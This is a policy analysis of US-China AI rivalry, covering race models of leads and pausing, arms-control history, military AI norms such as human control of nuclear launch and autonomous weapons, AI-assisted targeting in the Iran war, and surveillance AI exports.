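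A China six or seven months behind is a capable laggard. If its relations with the United States became bad enough, a modest American lead would, in this model, be more dangerous than either parity or a much larger lead. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this result as a reason to widen or narrow the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may be better. They also assume that the two countries settle on the safest stable outcome available, so real rivals could do worse.

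### How much a small lead decides

A six-month lead matters more in some races than in others. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves a country's chance of winning. A country ahead by 0.1 on their scale wins about 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 10, and more than 99 percent if it is 50.

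They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A developer has more reason to skip a month of tests if that month determines who wins than if the result depends mostly on luck. A race to build the first superintelligence could be very decisive, while a race to equip an army with slightly better drones probably isn't.

Decisiveness also affects whether the two governments should tell each other how advanced they are. They might compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but drop their precautions if they learn that they are close. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race is safer when both countries know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

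This qualifies Armstrong's finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because his model assumes the leading team always wins. The exchange of testing methods planned for the SI Dialogue is therefore more likely to be harmful if leaders in Washington and Beijing think a lead of a few months will decide the race.

### An example with and without a lead

The model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to calculate the effect of a lead. Each country either races to superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. A country that pauses can still win, but it gives up 0.15 in capability compared with one that races. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

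In this example, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to its rival, which is the harshest rivalry the model allows. Losing control is worth −*C* to both countries, so if *C* is 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. Luck plays some part, and a country that is ahead by 0.2 wins 88 percent of the time if both countries make the same choice.

Suppose *C* is 2 and the countries are level. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.50 on average. If China races alone, it wins 82 percent of the time. Winning that way is worth only 0.55 on average (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) because of the risk of losing control, so China gets 0.45. The American payoff again comes first.

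At parity:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| **The United States races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

With an American lead of 0.2:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **The United States races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

At parity, the United States and China face a trust dilemma, and an agreement to pause is possible. If the United States leads, it does better by pausing whatever China does. But China does better by racing whatever the United States does, because its chance of winning is 12 percent if both pause and 38 percent if it races alone. The lead therefore replaces a possible agreement with a situation in which the United States is careful and China cuts corners.

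The outcome depends on how bad losing control would be (*C*). At parity, a mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches about 1.6, but a mutual race is also stable until *C* reaches about 8.9. If the United States leads by 0.2, it pauses whatever China does once *C* is above about 1.35, while China races until *C* reaches about 3.6. The next table applies the same formulas to other leads, with the chance of losing control in brackets.

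| American lead | Stable outcome if *C* is 2 | Stable outcome if *C* is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) |
| 0.1 | Both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) |
| 0.2 | The United States pauses, China races (6%) | Both pause (0%) |
| 0.5 | The United States pauses, China races (0.4%) | Both pause (0%) |

If *C* is 5, a lead of 0.1 or more is useful because it removes the need for trust. China can count on the United States to pause, and fears losing control enough to pause as well.

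If *C* is 2, a small lead is the worst position, because China will not pause and the United States is not far enough ahead to pause alone. A lead of 0.2 is safer, and parity is safer than that only if the two governments have more than a 62 percent chance of agreeing to pause. A very large lead is nearly safe even though China races, because China almost never wins. That result supports Drexel, but a country trying to build such a lead may first have to pass through the most dangerous range.

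Nobody knows where the current lead falls on this scale, because that depends on how long a pause would have to last. Suppose capability grows steadily. If a pause lasted a year, a seven-month lead would equal about 0.09, in the range where both countries race if *C* is 2. If a pause lasted only four months, the same lead would equal about 0.26, and the United States could pause.

#### Limits of the example

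In the model, each country chooses only once, but real governments can change course when they see what the other does. The model has only two players, who agree on how bad losing control would be, and it ends as soon as one of them builds superintelligence.

The 15 percent risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the risk were 5 percent, *C* would have to reach about 2.9, instead of 1.6, for a mutual pause to be stable at parity. The model also ties risk to speed, so a country gains less from racing when the risk is lower.

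Luck matters even more. If its role doubled, a mutual race at parity would be stable only until *C* reached about 2.2, instead of 8.9. This fits the finding that less decisive races are usually safer.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A lead can also affect whether the two countries have anything to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. In their model, the leading country shares some of its older AI discoveries, and the laggard gives up its own research toward an AI breakthrough that would end the contest. If either country breaks the deal, the race resumes.

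Sharing knowledge would work better than paying the laggard not to race, because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. A leader paying in installments would stop once it was too far ahead to fear the laggard. If it paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

In one of the paper's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. If it is three or more ahead, the leader will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. This pattern appears when ordinary AI progress is worth a moderate amount and the breakthrough is worth a lot. If ordinary progress is worth very little, a laggard far behind gives up. If ordinary progress is worth too much, both countries race regardless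 of the gap.

China is unlikely to give up, because Chinese companies already make useful products with ordinary AI. A larger American lead might therefore make a deal less likely by giving Washington less reason to offer one. Aschenbrenner instead expected the United States to use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime.

American policy is far from this bargain. Greer kept advanced chips out of the September talks, and earlier that month three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. A narrower version in which the United States shares methods for making AI safe might be possible. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the coded locks on its nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United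 States too.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The best argument for premise 4, that an American lead would prevent the race to the bottom, is Aschenbrenner's claim that a leading country can use some of its lead to work on safety. The example above supports part of this claim. When *C* is 2, the United States pauses whatever China does if the United States is 0.2 ahead, but at parity it pauses only if it expects China to pause too.

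*Against racing to AGI* sets out a stronger version of the argument before rejecting it. In this version, safety researchers need to study the most capable models, since results from weaker ones may not carry over, and the best models can help with the research. The leading country therefore sees new dangers first and has some months to deal with them before its rival has equally dangerous systems.

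Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing reduces the value of that research. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Much safety research also consists of tests for when a developer should stop, which achieve little if the developer is unwilling to. Some dangers also require laws or treaties, and Congress and diplomats would not act much faster just because AI develops faster.

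These are good objections to racing for a lead, but they do not apply to a country that already has a lead and slows down. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on whether the United States would slow down.

So far the Trump administration has opposed slowing AI development both when the American lead looked small and when it looked large. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 briefly topped a ranking of coding models, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. In September, Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Another president might use a lead differently.

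The companies seem more willing. The day before Trump spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed his position, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported a more controlled pace.

But these companies compete with one another as well as with China. On Artificial Analysis's index in November, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that ranked between Anthropic's best and the best Chinese one. Anthropic could not use a seven-month lead over China to slow down without falling behind its American rivals. American companies could use the national lead this way only if they slowed down together, which would probably require the government's help.

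A government that wanted to slow down would also have to decide how much of its lead to give up. If its advisers estimated the lead at four to nine months, it could count on only four. Even those four months could be lost if a rival stole the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies could not reliably prevent a determined government from stealing their models and were unlikely to be able to soon.

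Extra time might not make the world safer even if the United States used it for safety work. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which enmity is fairly low and one country is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither country uses it while the gap lasts. If safety work reduces that chance to just under 17 percent, both use it immediately, and the overall risk rises. Partial progress on safety can do harm by making a dangerous system seem acceptable. This is less likely when enmity is high, because the rivals may already be using their most powerful systems.

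#### The case against racing has a gap too

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because being first may bring less than people expect. A country might be able to use advanced AI to dominate another only if its AI were many generations ahead, and such a lead would be hard to get because rivals can copy, steal or sabotage.

They illustrate this with payoffs. A country gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not the country itself races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. A country that is certain its rival will hold back therefore has no reason to race. But if there is even a small chance that the rival will race, racing is the better choice, because it loses nothing if the rival holds back and gains 1 if the rival races.

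Their case therefore depends on two further claims. One is that a country can make its rival less likely to race by not racing itself. The other is that cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, which would make mutual restraint better than racing alone. Both claims are plausible for the United States and China because neither government is yet doing everything it could to win. In 2025, for example, both countries were still releasing many of their models for anyone to download. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race either way.

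Rendall and colleagues add that the two governments may disagree about who is ahead. AI is harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so in a crisis both governments might believe they could win a war. An American lead would not make China more cautious if China did not recognize it, and might frighten China into taking risks if China overestimated it.

### Did Cold War arms limits come with parity?

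The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit the number of their strategic weapons when they were nearly equal, after failing to agree on arms control when the United States was far ahead. This is the opposite of what we would expect if near equality made cooperation harder. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected the plan. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defenses, and Kosygin refused. Formal talks began in 1969, at about the time the Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based long-range missiles, and the two countries signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972.

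Parity was probably not the only cause of the 1972 limits. By then each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and both wanted to avoid the cost of a race in missile defenses. The limits also left plenty of room for competition, and both countries went on to put more warheads on each missile. But if the Soviet government had accepted a limit in 1963, it would have locked in its own inferiority. China now gives a similar reason for staying out of nuclear disarmament talks.

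The United States and the Soviet Union reached other kinds of agreement before they had nuclear parity. In 1963, when the United States had six or seven times as many warheads, they set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban still allowed underground tests, so the Soviet Union could continue to catch up.

Parity may be less useful with AI than with nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager point out that a country that can destroy its enemy even after being attacked has little military need for more weapons, so a nuclear race can stop there. AI has no obvious stopping point like that, because better models keep bringing new economic and military uses, so two countries with equally good models could both still want better ones.

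If the Cold War is a guide, an American lead of several months should not prevent China from reporting incidents or exchanging methods for testing models, since neither would stop it from catching up. But China would have a strong reason to reject a limit on how capable models may become while it was behind, unless the limit was high enough to let Chinese companies catch up.

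## Military norms: human control over weapons and nuclear decisions

A limit on how capable AI may become would hold China back in a way that a promise to keep a person in charge of a weapon would not. For example, China could make that promise about its nuclear missiles and keep building more. This may be why the two governments have endorsed human control over weapons more readily than other limits on AI.

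"Human control" can refer to three separate norms:

- Only a person may decide to use a nuclear weapon.
- A person must exercise judgment over whom or what a conventional weapon attacks.
- When software suggests a target, people must check carefully that it is a military one.

An army can follow one of these norms while breaking another. For example, an officer who approves each strike after a ten-second glance at a screen exercises some judgment over lethal force but takes little care.

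### Nuclear launch

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, according to The White House (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

The two governments had never said this together before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, according to a White House transcript (2024). He worried more about the long-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI agreeing on almost nothing in either field. He had no assurance that Trump would stand by the statement. When a reporter said that China had recently refused to sign a document with a similar provision at a summit in Seoul, Sullivan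 would not speculate about why China's position had changed.

As far as outsiders know, the statement did not require either government to change anything. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. China publishes little about its nuclear command, but the Party leadership controls the arsenal tightly and seems unlikely to delegate a launch to software. The statement could matter more later if a general in either country proposes automatic retaliation, because someone who opposes the idea could quote the president's own commitment.

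The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. If an AI system gave Xi or Trump the same warning, with a stated confidence of 95 percent and eight minutes to respond, a person would still decide, consistent with the statement, but the software would have strongly influenced the decision.

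A broader UN resolution, adopted in December 2025, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which include the networks that carry warnings and orders. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and China was not among the nine opponents. All three Western governments had promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear use, so the American vote is weak evidence of any plan to automate a launch. They may not want the General Assembly to set rules for their nuclear forces.

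Both countries are modernizing their nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make nuclear decisions for them. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness, according to Asia Financial. Forces at high readiness can launch sooner, which may tempt leaders to rely on software to interpret warnings of an attack. Rivalry with the United States is a plausible cause of that temptation, since China has long worried that an American first strike could destroy a small arsenal. But there is no public evidence that either country has loosened human control over launch.

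### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is broader than the nuclear statement but much less precise, and it does not appear in any written statement. Besides the rule about launching a "major military operation", Bessent gave a wider version, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times.

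The two versions would affect existing ship defenses differently. Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile on its own, because sailors may not react in time. Chinese warships carry similar guns. If a person must take part in every military decision that software makes, both navies would have to switch off the automatic mode. They could leave it on, and probably would, if the rule applied only to the start of a major operation.

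Trump partly confirmed the understanding the day after the meeting, when he spoke of "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or which operations are "major", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent said the arrangement would not affect the two countries' competition in AI. His claim is easy to believe, because both militaries probably already comply with the arrangement on the narrow reading.

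Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Liao wants specialists to identify specific scenarios in which an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. The two governments could do this together without revealing much about their weapons, and it would help them define "major" clearly enough for an officer to apply.

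### Two definitions and one drone

The United States has a detailed public policy on autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

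China has published no equivalent rules for its own army. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks in Geneva, it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It defined unacceptable weapons by five features, so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no weapons that armies want to buy.

An army might launch a drone toward an area of 100 square kilometers. The drone circles for up to an hour, compares its camera images with stored images of radar vehicles, and dives at the first match. A soldier chooses the area and launches the drone but does not approve the specific target before the drone attacks. The soldier can call it back as long as the radio link works.

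Under the American directive, this drone is an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon would have to test it and put it through both reviews, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the reviews for an urgent military need. The Pentagon could then approve the drone, because a commander who chooses the place, the time and the type of target may be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgment.

The Chinese features lead to a different classification:

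| Feature of an "unacceptable" weapon | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| It carries enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | Probably not, because a soldier chose the area and can recall it |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, while the radio link works |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it looks for radar vehicles |
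| It learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No |

If a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five features, few armies would want an unacceptable weapon, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The Chinese paper says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. A drone whose radio link is jammed no longer meets that condition, but it still lacks most of the features of an unacceptable weapon. The paper does not settle how to treat weapons that fall between the two categories, as many real drones would.

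The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a definition close to the American one. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under its proposal, an army could use the drone against radar vehicles within limits, but could not program it to look for soldiers.

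The two governments therefore disagree about what to call the drone, but neither would ban it. The American policy is stricter in practice because it adds tests and reviews, but a defense secretary can rewrite it because it is not a law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had not passed either by late November, according to Frudd.

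### Votes and signatures

Since 2023 governments have discussed military AI at three summits, in the UN General Assembly and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus.

| Text or meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023: call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
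| US-led political declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Led | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024: blueprint for action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | For | Abstained |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | For |
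| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not among the nine against |
| Summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| CCW expert group's text, September 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| CCW review conference, November 2026 | Resisted a binding treaty, joined consensus | Open to a new protocol, joined consensus |

The American votes changed the most. The United States also supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later. Its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution three years in a row. The change of American administration explains the new votes much better than anything China did.

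China appears more willing than the United States to accept a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among 40 countries that wanted new international law, but noted that China wanted it to cover only the use of autonomous weapons. Such a ban would still let every army develop and stockpile them. In 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", and that the CCW was the best place for it. A single government can block a decision in the CCW, so China could support a treaty there with little risk that one would be adopted soon.

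The members have made some progress in defining autonomous weapons. In March 2026 their draft covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint, and proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a safeguard. This definition would clearly cover the drone in the example. In September the expert group reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step toward talks on a treaty. China did not block it, even though its own definition of an unacceptable weapon is much narrower. However, agreeing on a definition does not commit any country to limit these weapons.

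The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. The United States had proposed taking up to five years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. After a week of talks, the members agreed to spend two more years developing an agreement, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

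Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarizes reporting by The Guardian, reports that Russia led the opposition. Diplomats said Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that same week, but still hesitated to accept a binding treaty. An understanding between two leaders can make a treaty easier to reach, but it can also give a government a reason to say it does not need one.

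Even a firm agreement between the United States and China would not have produced a treaty in the CCW talks in Geneva, because Russia could still have vetoed it. The countries that banned landmines and cluster munitions avoided this problem by negotiating outside the CCW, but the United States, China and Russia never joined either ban.

### A memorandum for military crises

A hotline is useful when a weapon does something nobody ordered. Suppose an uncrewed American boat in the South China Sea misidentifies a Chinese coast guard ship as an attacker and fires on it. The Chinese commander would want to know within minutes whether a person ordered the shot, and the American commander might not know either.

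In September 2026, the two governments agreed to finish a memorandum on military crisis communication. It is about crises in general rather than AI, but could cover an accident like this one. China proposed it and is keen to have it, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, and the two governments had not settled the text by mid-November.

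The senior Chinese delegate at the early November talks in Washington was a deputy bureau director, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Experts cited by Kommersant consider this working group too junior to handle a major crisis. They say existing arrangements can deal with a collision at sea but not a nuclear alert or a confrontation over Taiwan.

The memorandum would be a confidence-building measure, and its value would depend on whether officers used it. The two militaries made little use of the channel that China agreed to restore in November 2023, according to UA.News. A useful memorandum might specify who must answer, how quickly, and whether a government should disclose that a machine acted without an order. Such a disclosure would be awkward for either government because it would mean admitting that it had lost control of a weapon.

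### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that they used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude. The main system, Palantir's Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers choose and rank targets.

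One strike hit a school in Minab, killing about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

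These accounts do not necessarily conflict. Maven could have worked as designed and still presented an old record of the building as current, and an officer could have approved the strike because the software's list looked reliable. AI may also have made no difference. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building and the databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at an old address. An investigation of Minab could probably settle much of the dispute by establishing when someone last updated the record, what the software displayed, and how long anyone spent checking it.

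If a person did approve the strike, the American military formally exercised human judgment over lethal force. The norm at issue is how carefully that person had to check the target. China has ratified a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Neither the nuclear statement nor the Shenzhen understanding addresses how careful a person's check must be.

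Speed makes it harder to check targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams shared the work, each would have about 14 minutes per target, although planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The US Army has aimed for a much faster pace. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to work toward 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with about 20 people. If only one person worked on each decision, they would have 72 seconds to make it.

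The Pentagon also weakened some of its safeguards before the war. In 2025 it roughly halved the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing and moved to close its office for reducing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the cuts to the testing office would save money and remove duplication. No public evidence shows that these steps caused the mistake at Minab, but they suggest that the institutions that support careful targeting have become weaker.

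### Drones, jamming and small wars

In Ukraine, many drones carry software that takes over for the last 500 meters of an attack, according to Mother Jones. Russian and Ukrainian jammers often cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is more likely to hit. A person has usually already picked the target, so these drones are only semi-autonomous under the American directive.

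The argument over whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends largely on this distinction. IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in combat, while the Red Cross says autonomous weapons are already a reality. Moving from one kind to the other may take only a software update that lets a drone choose among several vehicles when it loses contact with its pilot.

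Other wars have also made drones and AI targeting more common. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, and some of the drones were semi-autonomous, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025.

Rivalry between the United States and China did not cause most of this. Ukraine automated the last part of an attack because of Russian jamming, and would have had the same reason if the United States and China were allies. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says individuals and criminal groups can now buy or build autonomous weapons. These cases support Drexel's view that the two countries have only medium influence over norms in war.

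### What the Chinese military writes and buys

In 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, urged great powers to "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems" and opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority, according to the South China Morning Post. The Chinese military's own plans are less restrained. Liao says that it wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Chinese strategists expect "intelligentized" wars, in which AI would help with everything from reconnaissance to command.

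Chinese research and procurement fit this aim. In October 2025 Reuters reported on military tenders that called for DeepSeek's models, and on a Chinese university team that said its DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task the team said would take human planners 48 hours. Such claims may be partly advertising, and the tenders don't show that the military can use the technology it requests.

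In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defense experts, too, worried about poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing. An officer who does not trust a system has a practical reason to keep a person in charge of it, whether or not diplomats agree on norms.

A decline in Chinese standards would be harder to detect than a decline in American ones. China has no published rules like Directive 3000.09 that it could visibly weaken, and it has not fought a major war since 1979. Journalists can investigate an American strike like the one in Minab, Iran, and compare it with American policy. There is no comparable Chinese campaign to examine, so the lack of a similar Chinese incident is not evidence that China takes greater care.

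### How much of this does rivalry explain?

Rivalry does cause some changes. In 2023 the Pentagon started a program called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous drones, and its leaders said openly that they wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. In September 2026, a few days after Xi left Washington, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd. But buying more drones does not lower standards unless the armies also reduce testing or human judgment to get them sooner.

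Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is better evidence of a race to the bottom. In it, he describes military AI as a race and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Chinese military writers likewise treat the United States as the opponent whose decisions China must outpace. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted responsible limits but feared accepting tighter ones than its adversaries.

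That dilemma is most plausible in a war between the United States and China. If Chinese missiles could reach an American carrier within minutes, an American commander who waited for a lawyer to review each target might lose the ship, and a Chinese commander could fear the same from American missiles. An agreement would have to allow automatic defenses like Phalanx, or neither navy would follow it.

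Planning for a war with China may have encouraged the American military to build fast targeting systems, but China did not force it to use them at full speed in the Iran war. Checking whether a building in Minab was still a military site would have given China no advantage, and the United States did not need an agreement with anyone to do it.

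## Surveillance norms: what states may do to their own people

Restraint in domestic surveillance depends even less on an agreement between the United States and China. Arms control involves a trade because each side fears the other's missiles, but neither government fears the other's domestic surveillance, so neither would give up much to end it. That helps explain why Drexel rates the potential for cooperation on state power as negligible.

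Each government has a stake when the other's surveillance crosses a border. In 2023 American prosecutors charged two men with running an unofficial Chinese police station in Manhattan, and one later pleaded guilty. But most surveillance takes place within a country's own borders, and domestic demand, imported technology and weak laws explain its growth better than rivalry does.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

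In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what drives Chinese surveillance. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government purchasing records and found 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

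Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7.

Some other factor, such as a city's rapid growth, could raise both unrest and police spending. To check this, Beraja and colleagues predicted local unrest from the weather there, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest but is unlikely to change a police budget directly. This method gave a larger estimated effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

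Facial recognition software also seems to reduce unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more of the software. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

The companies benefited too. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. This may be partly because police contracts can give a company street video to train its software on.

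Beraja and colleagues provide strong evidence that unrest leads to surveillance, but they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Their counts of unrest come from news reports, which censorship could distort, although they argue that censors mostly leave local unrest alone. The process by which unrest leads to surveillance does not depend on what the United States does. An American ban on facial recognition, for example, would not make Chinese officials less afraid of protesters.

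### Who buys surveillance AI

In a second study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, followed the technology abroad. They found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021 in company announcements and news reports. China and the United States were the two largest exporters:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export deals | 250 | 215 |
| Countries supplied, among the 100 largest economies | 83 | 57 |
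| Average number of deals with a mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average number of deals with a weak democracy or autocracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies tend to be richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced products. Relative to those products, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was close to zero.

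Weak democracies and autocracies, but not mature democracies, also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. These governments therefore seem to buy facial recognition for much the same reason as Chinese police.

The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other political institutions. The cameras may not have caused the decline, since a government that already plans to harass its opponents may buy cameras to help it do so. But the seller can make the plan easier to carry out. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

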